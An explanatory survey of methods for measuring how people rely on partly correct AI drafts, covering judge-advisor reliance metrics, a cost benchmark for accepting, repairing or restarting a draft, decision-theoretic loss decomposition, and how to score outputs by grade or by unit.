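# Measuring reliance on partially correct AI drafts

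## Why right-or-wrong measures of reliance fail for drafts

An AI draft is a text, program or analysis that an AI system produces and a person then finishes. Such a draft can be both useful and partly wrong. Suppose an analyst asks a chatbot for a report on last quarter's sales and gets forty sentences, of which thirty-eight are correct. Of the other two, one puts growth at 12% when the accounts show 1.2%, and the other gives last year's number of customers. The analyst corrects the growth rate but overlooks the customer number. While tidying a correct sentence, the analyst also swaps the names of two regions by mistake. The report that goes to the board has thirty-eight correct sentences and two wrong ones, just as the draft did.

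Accept-and-repair reliance means starting from a draft and correcting it, rather than accepting or rejecting it whole. Overreliance means relying on AI output more than its quality warrants, and underreliance means relying on it less. Accept-and-repair reliance is hard to score because researchers built the usual measures of both for advice that is either right or wrong, such as a diagnosis or a yes-or-no classification. Those measures are still worth knowing in detail because much of the published evidence on reliance depends on them, and any replacement has to address the reason each one fails on a draft.

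### Reliance and trust

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, treat reliance as observable behaviour and distinguish it from trust, which is the attitude of expecting an advisor to help when one is uncertain and vulnerable. Either can occur without the other. A customer may distrust a bank advisor but still follow the advice as the best option available, or trust the advisor in general but reject one recommendation that looks mistaken. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) makes the same distinction, between accepting vulnerability and acting on advice.

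People also rely on AI for reasons that have little to do with trust. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, mention saving time and reducing workload. An analyst with an hour left before a board meeting may send a draft without trusting it much. A questionnaire about trust would miss this, so it cannot replace a record of what the analyst did.

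Older papers often blur the distinction. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020), for instance, counts how often people adopt an AI's prediction and calls the result a measure of trust. Readers can tell what such a paper measured more reliably from what the researchers counted than from the term they used.

### The judge-advisor experiment

Most of the standard measures belong to the judge-advisor experiment, a design psychologists first used to study advice between people. A person (the judge) answers a question alone, sees the advisor's answer and then answers again. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies of reliance on AI, 20 of which had people decide in two or more steps like this. The first answer records what the person would have done without the advice.

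The simplest measure does not need that record:

$$\text{agreement fraction} = \frac{\text{final answers that match the AI's}}{\text{all decisions}}$$

Its weakness is that it also counts people who would have given the same answer anyway. The switch fraction removes them:

$$\text{switch fraction} = \frac{\text{answers changed to match the AI's}}{\text{decisions where the first answer differed from the AI's}}$$

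Suppose a person answers 100 questions, agrees with the AI from the start on 70, and switches to its answer on 12 of the other 30. Agreement is 82% and the switch fraction is 40%. A study that divided the switches by all 100 decisions would report a switch fraction of 12% for the same behaviour, so readers need to know the denominator as well as the measure's name.

For numerical estimates there is a graded measure, the weight of advice:

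$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}}$$

Weight of advice measures how far a person moves from their first estimate toward the advice, where 0 means no movement and 1 means full adoption. Someone who first guesses 100, sees advice of 140 and settles on 130 has a weight of 0.75. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) explains that this is better than measuring how close the final estimate is to the advice, because a person who ends close to the advice may have started there. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) points out that the ratio is unreliable when the first estimate and the advice nearly coincide. For example, a first guess of 100, advice of 102 and a final answer of 110 give a weight of 5. *GPT has become financially literate* (2023) winsorizes values outside the range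 from 0 to 1, moving them to the nearest limit. This keeps one extreme answer from dominating an average, but it also hides that the person overshot the advice.

None of these three measures accounts for whether the advice was good. Schemmer and colleagues proposed a pair of rates that do. If the first answer, the advice and the final answer can each only be right or wrong, they can combine in eight ways. The rates cover only the four in which the first answer and the advice differ, because when the two agree, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or simply held the same view. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) makes the same argument.

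| First answer | AI advice | Final answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Underreliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance |

Relative AI reliance (RAIR) measures how often a person ends up right when their first answer was wrong and the AI's advice was right. Relative self-reliance (RSR) measures how often a person stays right when their first answer was right and the AI's advice was wrong.

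$$\text{RAIR} = \frac{\text{correct AI reliance}}{\text{correct AI reliance} + \text{underreliance}}$$

$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\text{correct self-reliance}}{\text{correct self-reliance} + \text{overreliance}}$$

Both rates would be 1 for a perfect judge of advice. A person who follows everything scores 1 on RAIR and 0 on RSR, and a person who ignores everything scores the reverse, which is why neither rate is much use without the other. (Anyone copying formulas from the review by Raees and Papangelis should check them first. Its appendix prints the weight of advice upside down, and its formula for RSR has the same sum above and below the line, so it always comes to 1.)

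In their own experiment, Schemmer and colleagues had 200 people each judge whether 16 hotel reviews were fake or genuine, with advice from an AI that was right on half of them. One group saw only the AI's verdict, while the other also saw highlighting on the words that had influenced it. RAIR was 38.9% with highlighting and 29.6% without, a difference that only just reached significance. RSR hardly differed (69.5% and 71.9%). Average trust ratings were also close (4.40 and 4.45 on a seven-point scale), and final accuracy did not differ significantly. Someone who measured only accuracy and trust would have concluded that the highlighting had no effect.

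### Physicians with cited advice

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) used the two rates in a more recent and more realistic study, *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. They gave 46 physicians 16 multiple-choice questions each on skin diseases, for a total of 736 decisions. The physicians first answered alone. They then saw the answer of CORA, a system in which a large language model (LLM, the kind of model behind chatbots) answers from passages that it retrieves and cites. They rated whether each cited passage supported CORA's answer, then kept or changed their own answer.

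Physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They changed 110 answers from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong. They used good advice and resisted bad advice at about the same rate, with relative AI reliance (RAIR) of 64.3% (110 of 171 cases) and relative self-reliance (RSR) of 64.6% (31 of 48).

The averages hide a large split between physicians who judged at least one citation supportive and those who found no support. When CORA was right and the physician had been wrong, physicians who saw support took the advice in 93 of 121 cases (76.9%), compared with 17 of 50 (34.0%) for those who saw none. When CORA was wrong and the physician had been right, physicians who saw support kept their correct answer in only 8 of 23 cases (34.8%), compared with 23 of 25 (92.0%) for those who saw none. Seeing support was associated with better use of good advice and much worse resistance to bad advice.

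It is unclear how much the citations caused this. The physicians rated support after they had seen CORA's answer, and those already inclined to believe it may have read the passages more generously. Chanda and colleagues did not experimentally vary citation quality, and they acknowledge that the estimates for wrong advice rest on few cases. The design also cannot separate CORA's effect from that of thinking again.

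The study's counts also show how much the rates depend on definitions. RAIR and RSR cover only 219 of the 736 decisions, because in the other 517 the physician and CORA were both right or both wrong at the start. The physicians went wrong in 17 of the 48 cases that RSR covers, an overreliance rate of 35%. Raees and Papangelis divide by all initial disagreements instead, which would make the rate between 6% and 8%. Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, in *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, also count it as correct AI reliance when people who were already right agree with right advice, which would raise the 64% to about 90%.

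Whether the physicians relied on CORA appropriately depends on the definition. Chanda and colleagues place them in the region of appropriate reliance because both rates are fairly high. Schemmer and colleagues count reliance as appropriate only if the person and the AI together do better than either alone. CORA's answers were right in 87.5% of the decisions, so a physician who copied them all could have expected to beat the assisted average of 82.6%.

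### What a draft breaks

These measures work because a multiple-choice question has one correct answer and the physician answers it twice. In all 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, people chose among fixed options, and only one study also asked for a numerical value. The review identifies generative AI and people's ability to change an AI's output as neglected subjects.

The sales report has no first answer, because the analyst had no view on the customer number before the draft supplied one. An experimenter could make the analyst write a full report beforehand, but that would remove most of the reason for using a chatbot, and the two reports would not line up sentence by sentence. A comparison group working without AI can show what people typically get wrong on their own, but not what this analyst would have written in this sentence. Without a first answer, the switch fraction,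 RAIR and RSR have no denominator. The finished text also doesn't show whether the analyst checked the thirty-seven correct sentences that remain or never looked at them.

People also don't decide whether to rely on a draft at a single moment. Ibrahim and colleagues stress that people work with LLMs in rounds of prompting and refinement, so reliance builds up over a conversation and it becomes hard to trace where an influence came from. The analyst might ask for a shorter version, paste in a table and ask again, and the wrong customer number might first appear in the third version. The chatbot may also have influenced which topics the report covers, and comparing individual sentences would not reveal that.

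The most damaging problem is that the draft is partly right and partly wrong. Passi and colleagues say that most, if not all, research on appropriate reliance assumes that the researcher knows the correct answer in advance and that an output is either entirely right or entirely wrong. Applying the second assumption to the sales report gives absurd results under either label. If two errors make the draft wrong, then any use of it is overreliance, and the correct response is to throw away thirty-eight sound sentences. If being 95% correct makes the draft right, then leaving the wrong customer number and growth rate in place counts as correct AI reliance.

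Passi and colleagues describe a proposal by Fok and Weld (2023) to grade the strategy instead of the result. Under this proposal, relying on an AI is appropriate when one can expect it to do better than oneself, even if it turns out to be wrong. Their example is a person who is right 60% of the time and an AI that is right 99.999% of the time, where following the AI makes sense despite its rare errors. This is a sensible way to judge whether the analyst should have started from the draft, given the effort of accepting, repairing or restarting it. It gives little help once the analyst is editing the draft and must decide which of the forty sentences to change.

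Hossain and Nawmi (2026), in *Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing*, go further and don't score correctness at all. They argue that academic writing has no discrete recommendation to accept and no signal of right or wrong to compare it with. They developed a 20-item questionnaire, tested on 382 undergraduates, that is meant to distinguish ways of using AI, such as critical evaluation and wholesale outsourcing. That may suit a teacher who wants to know how students work, but the sales report still needs some measure of correctness. How well the report is argued may be a matter of judgement, but its growth rate either matches the accounts or doesn't, and a questionnaire would not reveal that the analyst had missed the customer number.

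### From whole outputs to units

Ibrahim and colleagues attribute the difficulty to what they call the unit of reliance. With an LLM, this unit can be anything from a token (a word or part of a word) to a sentence or a whole topic. One person may rely on the same output differently at each level. The analyst, for example, accepted the chatbot's choice of topics and nearly all of its sentences but rejected one number.

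To measure reliance on partly correct outputs, they suggest edit distance (the number of changes needed to turn the draft into the final text), similarity of meaning at the sentence and paragraph level, and whether people accept each component. For long conversations, they suggest tracking how much of the AI's output people adopt from turn to turn. Where fluent text makes errors hard to spot, they suggest using controlled studies with planted errors to plot how often people rely on output against how often it is correct, and to record what people verify.

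Edit distance is easy to compute but also easy to misread. Changing 12% to 1.2% fixes a serious error by adding one character. Swapping the two regions takes more typing and makes the draft worse, yet edit distance alone would count it as the analyst's larger contribution. Component-level acceptance comes closer to what is needed, if someone also records which components were right.

Ibrahim and colleagues also want researchers to look at outcomes. They define overreliance as relying on the LLM and not achieving the desired result, and underreliance as not relying on it and failing where reliance alone would have succeeded. These definitions have a clear advantage in areas such as personal advice, where nobody can label an output as correct. With a draft, however, the all-or-nothing problem returns, because the report as a whole either achieves the desired result or doesn't. If the board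 needed an error-free report, the analyst and a colleague who sent the draft on unread both overrelied, and the measure doesn't record the analyst's one good correction.

A partially correct draft contains both sound and flawed parts, so reliance on it has to be scored below the level of the whole document. A unit is the smallest part of an output that receives its own score, such as a claim, a sentence or a line of code. A flawed unit contains an error, and a repair is a change that makes the unit correct. A residual error is an error in the final work, whether it came from the draft or from editing. At the unit level, overreliance means leaving flawed units in place, and underreliance means changing or discarding sound ones.

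Two of the draft's sentences were flawed. The analyst fixed one, overrelied on the other and needlessly changed a sound sentence. The final report has two errors, one from the chatbot and one from the analyst.

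## Deciding whether to accept, repair or start again

Counting the errors in the analyst's final report does not settle whether it was sensible to start from the chatbot's draft. Writing the report from nothing might have taken three times as long and left just as many mistakes. A benchmark for that choice has to include the work as well as the errors, so it compares expected costs:

$$\text{expected cost} = \text{working time} + (\text{chance of a residual error} \times \text{later cost of that error})$$

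Someone who accepts a draft does no further work and takes on the whole risk that it is wrong. Repairing it takes time and removes most of that risk. Starting again usually takes longest, and some risk remains because people make mistakes too. Overreliance and underreliance are then departures from the cheapest of the three choices, and their size is the excess cost:

$$\text{excess cost} = \text{expected cost of the choice made} - \text{expected cost of the cheapest choice}$$

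### Three drafts compared

Suppose that when an error reaches the board, corrections and a second meeting take 600 minutes in total. The analyst needs 90 minutes to write the report unaided, with a 5% chance of leaving an error. The table gives hypothetical times in minutes for three drafts of different quality.

| Draft | Accept | Repair | Start again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (30% chance of an error) | 0.30 × 600 = 180 | 30 + 0.06 × 600 = 66 | 90 + 0.05 × 600 = 120 |
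| Good (2% chance of an error) | 0.02 × 600 = 12 | 25 + 0.004 × 600 = 27.4 | 120 |
| Badly flawed (error almost certain) | nearly 600 | 100 + 0.15 × 600 = 190 | 120 |

Repairing is the best way to handle the ordinary draft. Compared with repairing, accepting it is overreliance and loses the equivalent of 114 minutes, while starting again is underreliance and loses 54. Repairing the good draft cuts the risk of an error from 2% to 0.4%, but it takes more time than preventing those errors is worth, so an analyst who repairs it underrelies by 15.4 minutes.

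The badly flawed draft is the least intuitive case. If a study scored each sentence, an analyst who spent 100 minutes fixing nearly everything in such a draft would look like an excellent reviewer. Under the time benchmark, the same analyst overrelied by 70 minutes, because the draft was not worth saving. A study therefore needs to score both the choice to accept, repair or start again and what the person did to each unit.

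The table assumes that repair takes a fixed amount of time, although users can choose how long to check a draft. It also assumes that only one serious error could remain. If there could be several, the total expected loss is the sum of the expected losses from each.

People do seem to weigh their options roughly like this. *OmniScribble* (2026) describes eight people using a tool that proposes animations for sketches, which they could accept, repair by hand or have the AI regenerate. They accepted most proposals immediately, but five of the eight stepped in at least once. Some left small flaws in a movement because they expected a later processing stage to smooth them out, so the remaining errors would do little harm. Regenerating could spoil parts that already worked, so participants often regenerated once to fix the overall motion and then made the final adjustments by hand. Eight people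 are too few to show how common such reasoning is, but their behaviour suggests that a high acceptance rate doesn't necessarily indicate carelessness. The study also adds a fourth option to the table, asking for a new draft, which takes little time but may produce another draft with errors.

### Good decisions and good outcomes

All the times in the table are expected values. The analyst is right to accept the good draft, even if it turns out to be one of the 2% with an error and the company loses 600 minutes. Accepting the ordinary draft is a bad decision, although there is a 70% chance that nothing goes wrong.

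Fok and Weld (*In Search of Verifiability*, 2023) prefer to grade a decision to rely on an AI by the strategy behind it instead of by its result, and call the two approaches strategy-graded and outcome-graded reliance. They give the example of two loan applications with identical details, for which an AI makes the same prediction. One borrower repays and the other defaults. Grading by outcome makes it appropriate to follow the AI in one case and inappropriate in the other, though nobody could have told the two applications apart.

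Grading by outcome can also hide large differences in performance. Fok and Weld imagine two people sorting images with help from an AI that is right only 10% of the time, but whose explanations let both people tell when it is right. The AI raises one person's accuracy from 80% to 82% and the other's from 50% to 55%. Both have near-perfect outcome-graded reliance, although one still gets almost half the images wrong.

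To use strategy-graded scoring, experimenters must decide what the person could have known about the AI's likely accuracy. Fok and Weld list several things a person could base this expectation on, including the AI's past record, the features of the case and the recommendation itself. For example, someone who knows that an AI rarely raises false alarms can accept its positive findings and check only the negative ones. With drafts, suppose an analyst knows that 30% of a chatbot's past sales reports contained an error. If the new report also has last year's date in its heading, the analyst has reason to expect a worse draft than usual. Experimenters who know exactly where the errors are should not assume that the analyst did.

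### Relying too much and relying in the wrong places

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates how often people follow an AI from how well they choose when to follow it. This distinction resolves a contradiction in the evidence. In many experiments, people with AI advice do worse than the AI would have done alone, which suggests that they should have followed it more, but researchers often find that most of the mistakes came from following wrong advice, which suggests that people should have followed it less.

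Their framework compares four scores. The rational baseline $R_\varnothing$ is the better of two fixed policies, always following the AI or always following one's own answer. The rational benchmark $R$ is the expected score of an ideal decision-maker who makes the best choice in each case, given the information available. $B$ is the score that people actually achieve. Between $R$ and $B$ lies $R^m$, the score of an ideal decision-maker who has to follow the AI exactly as often as the real person did, but picks the best cases for it. The gap between benchmark and baseline, $\Delta = R - R_\varnothing$, is the most that combining person and AI can add, and it serves as the unit for two losses:

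$$\text{reliance loss} = \frac{R - R^m}{\Delta} \qquad \text{discrimination loss} = \frac{R^m - B}{\Delta}$$

In a simplified example, a person and an AI disagree on ten yes-or-no questions, with the AI right on six and the person on four. An ideal decision-maker, assumed here to know who is right each time, would get all ten, which is the benchmark. Always following the AI would get six, which is the baseline. The real person follows the AI seven times, on five of the six questions where it is right and two of the four where it is wrong, and gets seven correct. An ideal decision-maker forced to follow the AI seven times would get nine. The person therefore loses one answer by following the AI once too often and two by following it on the wrong questions. As shares of the four-answer gap between baseline and benchmark, these are a reliance loss of 25% and a discrimination loss of 50%.

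Guo and colleagues used this distinction to reinterpret an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with AI advice. Explanations of the advice had not improved results, and Bansal and colleagues suspected that the explanations had made people rely on the AI too much. The reanalysis found that people did follow the AI more than was ideal, but that this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. Telling people how accurate an AI is overall may correct a general excess of reliance, but these participants needed help recognising which answers to doubt.

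Guo and colleagues also reanalysed Lai and Tan's study of fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better than the participants that always following it beat almost every group. Even the ideal decision-maker gained only slightly from having the human answers as well. An experiment like this has little room to show people and AI doing better together than the AI alone, and a designer can check for this beforehand by calculating $\Delta$ from pilot data.

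### Adapting the framework to drafts

Guo and colleagues restrict the decision to two options, the person's answer or the AI's. They acknowledge that this does not fit cases where people can settle on something in between, as they do when they repair a draft. Applying the framework to drafts requires letting the ideal decision-maker choose among accepting, repairing and starting again, and including working time in the score. The constrained ideal $R^m$ then has to match the real person's rates of accepting, repairing and starting again, instead of a single rate of following the AI.

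Suppose that half of the analyst's drafts are good and half are ordinary, with the costs given in the table. Accepting every good draft and repairing every ordinary one averages 39 minutes per draft. An analyst who can't tell them apart and repairs everything averages 46.7 minutes, a reliance loss of 7.7 minutes. Another analyst accepts half of the drafts, which is the ideal share, but picks them at random. This analyst averages about 71 minutes per draft, and the whole excess of 32 minutes is discrimination loss. Matching the ideal acceptance rate is therefore not evidence of good judgement, and someone who can't tell good drafts from ordinary ones does better to repair them all.

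A person can also rightly decide to repair a draft and then repair it badly, which can't happen when the choice is between two finished answers. If the analyst's repairs leave an error in 12% of ordinary drafts instead of 6%, the loss from repairing rises from 66 minutes to 102. Repairing still has the smallest loss of the options, so the way to avoid the extra 36 minutes is to edit better.

The benchmark is also harder to estimate for drafts. The ideal decision-maker needs the probability of an error given what the draft looks like, but every draft is a different text, so researchers can't observe the same one often enough to calculate it. Guo and colleagues face the same difficulty with hotel reviews and offer two approximations. One treats the observed results as if they had been certain all along, which sets an upper limit on the benchmark. The other groups similar cases and uses each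 group's average, which sets a lower limit. The upper limit gives the ideal decision-maker hindsight, which brings back the problem with grading by outcome. For drafts, researchers could group by subject and length and report both limits to show how much of the measured loss depends on hindsight.

### Better, similar or worse than one's own answer

Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, use a simpler benchmark. They define over-reliance as attempting to follow AI advice on a problem one would solve more effectively alone. A reliance drill tests for this by putting deliberate mistakes into the advice. Hunter and colleagues classify outcomes as appropriate, benign or undesirable, based on how the person responds and how good the advice is relative to the person's own answer. The benign outcomes fit most naturally where the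 two are about equally good, since little depends on the choice there.

| AI advice compared with the person's own answer | Person follows it | Person does not follow it |
|---|---|---|
| Better | Appropriate | Undesirable: underreliance |
| Similar | Benign | Benign |
| Worse | Undesirable: overreliance | Appropriate |

The table improves on right-or-wrong scoring because a draft can be worth using even if it contains errors. A draft with two errors counts as better if the analyst would have made five without it. The middle row also keeps a study from labelling people as over- or underreliant when either choice would have been about equally good.

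But the table has no column for repair, so it is misleading for the ordinary draft. That draft has a 30% chance of containing an error, against 5% for the analyst's own work, so not following it counts as appropriate. An analyst who takes that to mean starting again will spend 120 minutes on the report. Repairing the draft takes 66 minutes and leaves an error only slightly more often, so the draft can still be the best place to start even though it is worse than the analyst's own work.

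### When nobody knows the costs

The 600-minute penalty for an error is uncertain, but the best choice often doesn't depend on its exact value. For the ordinary draft, repair is best at any penalty between 125 and 6,000 minutes, so people who disagree widely about the stakes can still agree on what the analyst should have done. For the badly flawed draft, starting again is better than repair at any penalty, because it is quicker and less likely to leave an error. The choice for the good draft is more sensitive, because repair becomes better than acceptance once the penalty exceeds about 1,560 minutes. Researchers can report the range of penalties over which their verdict holds, and they should not call either choice a mistake when reasonable estimates fall on both sides of a threshold.

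A harder problem is that participants may weigh the consequences of their choices differently than the experimenter does. Guo and colleagues give this as one reason people can appear to follow the wrong rule. Another is that using the AI's answer may take less effort than producing their own. Raees and Papangelis note that people rely less blindly on AI when being right matters more to them, as when they are writing to their boss rather than judging the mood of a tweet. Someone paid a fixed fee to edit a stranger's sales report has little reason to spend 30 minutes on it. Experimenters can reduce the mismatch by telling participants what an error costs and paying them accordingly.

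At work, the job itself can create the mismatch. Suppose that only 60 of the 600 minutes fall on the analyst and the rest on colleagues. Accepting the ordinary draft then takes 18 minutes of the analyst's time and repairing it takes 33.6, so accepting is rational for the analyst. It is still overreliance for the company, because it takes 114 more minutes of total staff time than repairing. Anyone judging reliance therefore has to decide whose time to count.

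Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, analyse this conflict mathematically. In their model, a worker can do a task by hand, delegate it to an AI unchecked, or delegate it and check the result. The worker picks the option that is best for them, but the institution values success and failure differently. They prove that a tiny difference in checking ability can switch a worker abruptly from one option to another. They also show that people who check poorly can become less valuable to the institution once they have AI, even if they act rationally and judge the AI's accuracy correctly. A more capable AI can make this worse by leading more weak checkers to delegate. The problem also grows if workers overestimate the AI.

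In the basic model, a worker who finds an error redoes the whole task. Huang and colleagues also try a version in which correction takes only part of that effort, which is closer to repairing a draft, and the overall pattern stays the same. Rewarding workers for checking, where the institution can observe it, leads more of them to check. Such rewards are one answer to the argument that accountability justifies extra work. If the person who signs a report must be able to vouch for it, the institution can reward checking or forbid unchecked acceptance. The benchmark then becomes the least burdensome option that remains, so extra checking that the institution requires does not count as underreliance.

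### Measuring what people can do alone

The time it takes to start again depends on who is writing. A new employee who needs 200 minutes to write the report and leaves an error 10% of the time would have a total of 260 minutes once the risk of error is included. If repairing the badly flawed draft still came to 190 minutes on the same measure, repair would be the better choice for that employee. The benchmark therefore seems to require measuring everyone's unaided work, which is the first answer that is missing when people begin with a draft.

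The choice between accepting and repairing a draft depends only on the draft, the time repair would take and the errors that would remain. Unaided performance matters only when deciding whether to start again, and an average from similar people doing similar tasks without AI may be enough to estimate it.

Asking people for their own answer before they see the AI's can change how they rely on the AI. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues on predicting whether defendants would be re-arrested. Participants who made their own prediction before seeing the AI's had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss than those who saw the AI's prediction from the start.

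Separating the two conditions in time avoids some of this. Huang and colleagues use a dataset in which 33 clinicians diagnosed patients with and without AI, at least two weeks apart. For one clinician with 38 cases, they count a case as a success only if the diagnosis matched the experts' on all 14 conditions. The clinician succeeded in 17 cases alone and 15 with the AI, while the AI alone succeeded in 14. The clinician took about a third less time with the AI. By the cost formula, using the AI was worthwhile only if avoiding a wrong diagnosis is worth less than about six times the time an unaided diagnosis takes, which is hard to believe in medicine.

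Huang and colleagues infer from these results that the clinician caught about 9% of the AI's errors. With so few cases, that estimate is fragile, since it depends on the difference between 15 successes and 14. Their model also assumes that checking never spoils a correct output, so a clinician who fixed five wrong diagnoses and ruined four right ones would get the same 9%. They present the exercise as an illustration of how to fit the model. Applying the model to drafts would require a separate count of the sound units that people damage.

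### Practice and lost skill

Someone may also start again in order to learn. A trainee who sets aside the ordinary draft and writes the report unaided may spend 54 minutes more than the best alternative would have taken, but if the practice is worth an hour to the company, starting again was the better choice. The benchmark can include this benefit if researchers set its value before they see the data. Otherwise they could excuse any amount of wasted work as learning.

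Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish overreliance, a failure of judgement in a particular instance, from overdependence, a lasting habit of substituting AI for one's own judgement and learning. Either can occur without the other, and both can erode skills. A benchmark based on current ability can miss that erosion. Suppose that after a year of editing drafts, the analyst needs 150 minutes to write a report alone and leaves an error 10% of the time. Starting again now takes the equivalent of 210 minutes once the risk of error is counted, so repairing the badly flawed draft, at 190, has become the right choice. The analyst's loss from repairing it has fallen from 70 minutes to zero only because the analyst has become worse at writing reports alone. A study that follows people over months needs to measure their unaided work again and compare it with their performance at the start.

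## Choosing a correctness scale and a unit to score

To judge whether a draft was worth repairing, researchers need to know how correct it was before and after the repair. They can give the whole output one score, or split it into units and score each. A single score is quicker to produce and often closer to what an employer cares about, but it doesn't show which of the reviewer's changes helped.

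### Scores for a whole output

Researchers can mark an output as pass or fail, give it an ordinal grade such as poor, fair or good, add up points from a rubric, count the automated tests it passes, or ask whoever needs the work whether they would send it back. Pass or fail is the easiest to interpret, but it gives no credit to someone who fixes only some of a draft's errors.

The same percentage score can describe very different drafts. Suppose a programmer writes ten tests for a payroll program, nine for the layout of the payslip and one for the tax calculation. A program that prints the date in the wrong format and one that takes too much tax from everyone would both pass 90% of the tests, but the first needs a few minutes' work and the second is unusable.

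METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, compared several scales on the same work. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that gives AI agents real problems from open-source software projects and checks their solutions with automated tests. Four project maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, reviewed 296 AI-written patches without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. They would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their decisions. Some rejected patches were only untidy, while others did not fix the original problem.

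To estimate the inconsistency, METR also showed the maintainers 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted 68% of these, but on average rated them about 90% of the way to being mergeable. The AI models in the study date from 2024 and 2025, so the rejection rates are out of date, but the scales could give results that differ just as much for newer work.

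Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI warns that programmers often write tests for one particular change, and that such tests can reject other valid solutions. METR found this problem in only one of the 27 issues it checked, but the sample was small and came from a benchmark whose makers had already tried to remove such tests.

A rubric can prevent work with a fatal flaw from getting a high score. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding benchmark whose criteria are either blockers, which a maintainer would insist on before merging, or non-blockers, such as readability. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero, and the rest receive a weighted total. To check that a rubric separates good work from bad, each task's author writes four solutions of different quality and also tries to get a passing score with a deliberately wrong one.

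A score of zero can also mislead. In one task, an AI had to send all of a program's warnings through a new function. It used the function for the first line of a long warning and the old method for the other lines. The program's output was correct, but the patch failed a blocker because a later change to the function could have separated the lines. The zero doesn't show that the fix is small, which someone deciding whether to repair the patch would want to know.

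People can use an estimate of repair time, in minutes, directly when comparing whether to accept a draft, repair it or start again. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), researchers reviewed 15 AI-written patches and found none ready to merge, but they estimated that a person could fix each in 42 minutes on average. A study can report estimated repair time alongside the owner's decision to accept the work or send it back.

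### Why grades should not simply be averaged

Grades such as "unusable", "needs major repair", "needs minor repair" and "ready" are ordinal: their order is known, but the distances between them are not. Numbering them from 1 to 4 does not supply the distances, so any average of the grades depends on the numbers chosen. Syiem and Velloso (2026) point out in *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* that researchers could relabel a five-point scale as 1, 2, 7, 16 and 41 without losing any information.

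Suppose minor repairs take 15 minutes, major repairs take 80 and a ready report needs no work. One chatbot produces six ready reports and four that need major repair, for an average grade of 3.2. Another produces ten reports that need minor repair, for an average of 3.0. The first chatbot has the better average grade, but its reports take an average of 32 minutes to finish, compared with 15 for the second.

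*The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (2022) gives the conditions under which averaging ratings reverses the true preference between two systems. It also cites a survey in which 31 of 38 papers treated ratings as evenly spaced and only one justified doing so. The same problem affects a three-point scale of incorrect, partially correct and fully correct, which *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) classes as ordinal. Giving half a point for "partially correct" assumes that such an answer is worth exactly half as much as a fully correct one.

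The Wilcoxon signed-rank test, a common way to compare a draft's grade with the grade of the finished version, has the same flaw. Many researchers use it because it does not assume normally distributed data. But the test starts by subtracting one grade from the other, so Syiem and Velloso consider it unsuitable for strictly ordinal data. In their sample of 94 papers from a leading conference on human-computer interaction, researchers used it 61 times.

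Syiem and Velloso recommend cumulative link models, which treat each grade as a band on a hidden continuous scale and estimate from the data where each band ends. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends a related model that also allows for strict and lenient raters:

$$P(\text{grade} = k) \propto \exp\left(\sum_{j=1}^{k} (\theta - \delta - \alpha - \tau_j)\right)$$

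Here $\theta$ is the ability of the system that produced the output, $\delta$ is the difficulty of the task, $\alpha$ is the severity of the rater and $\tau_j$ is the threshold for moving up to grade $j$. The thresholds need not be evenly spaced. A strict rater has a high $\alpha$, which makes high grades less likely for every output they grade. Because the model estimates severity separately from ability, a system does not get a lower ability estimate just because the strictest rater graded its output.

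Averaging grades is easier to defend if each grade stands for a known quantity, such as minutes spent on repairs. In that case, researchers may as well average the minutes directly.

Raters can agree with each other even when a grading scale doesn't work. In *Rating the Raters* (2026), AI raters agreed well on how violent a text was, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.758 (1 would be perfect agreement), even though the steps of the scale were out of order. Exact grades can also be hard to reproduce. *Autorubric* (2026) reports that an AI judge gave the correct answer on 87% of factual criteria. On ordinal criteria, it gave the exact grade only 44% of the time but came within one grade 87% of the time. The two sets of criteria covered different qualities, so the difference may not be due to the number of available grades.

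### Splitting a draft into units

To score by unit, researchers split the draft into units, label each one as sound or flawed, match the draft to the final version and classify every change.

| Unit | Useful for | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Token | Recording exactly which characters or words changed | Few tokens are right or wrong on their own |
| Line of code | Locating a fault such as one bad condition | Moving or reformatting a line looks like a change |
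| Sentence | Splitting text quickly and consistently | One sentence can contain several claims |
| Claim | Checking facts against sources | People can split the same sentence differently |
| Function | Testing what a piece of code does | A long function can contain several faults |

The choice of unit can change the score even when the errors stay the same. Suppose a brief has 20 sentences with two claims each, and 10 of the 40 claims are wrong. The brief is 75% correct when scored by claim. If the wrong claims occur in pairs, five sentences contain errors, and the brief is also 75% correct when scored by sentence. If each wrong claim is in a different sentence, only 50% of the sentences are correct.

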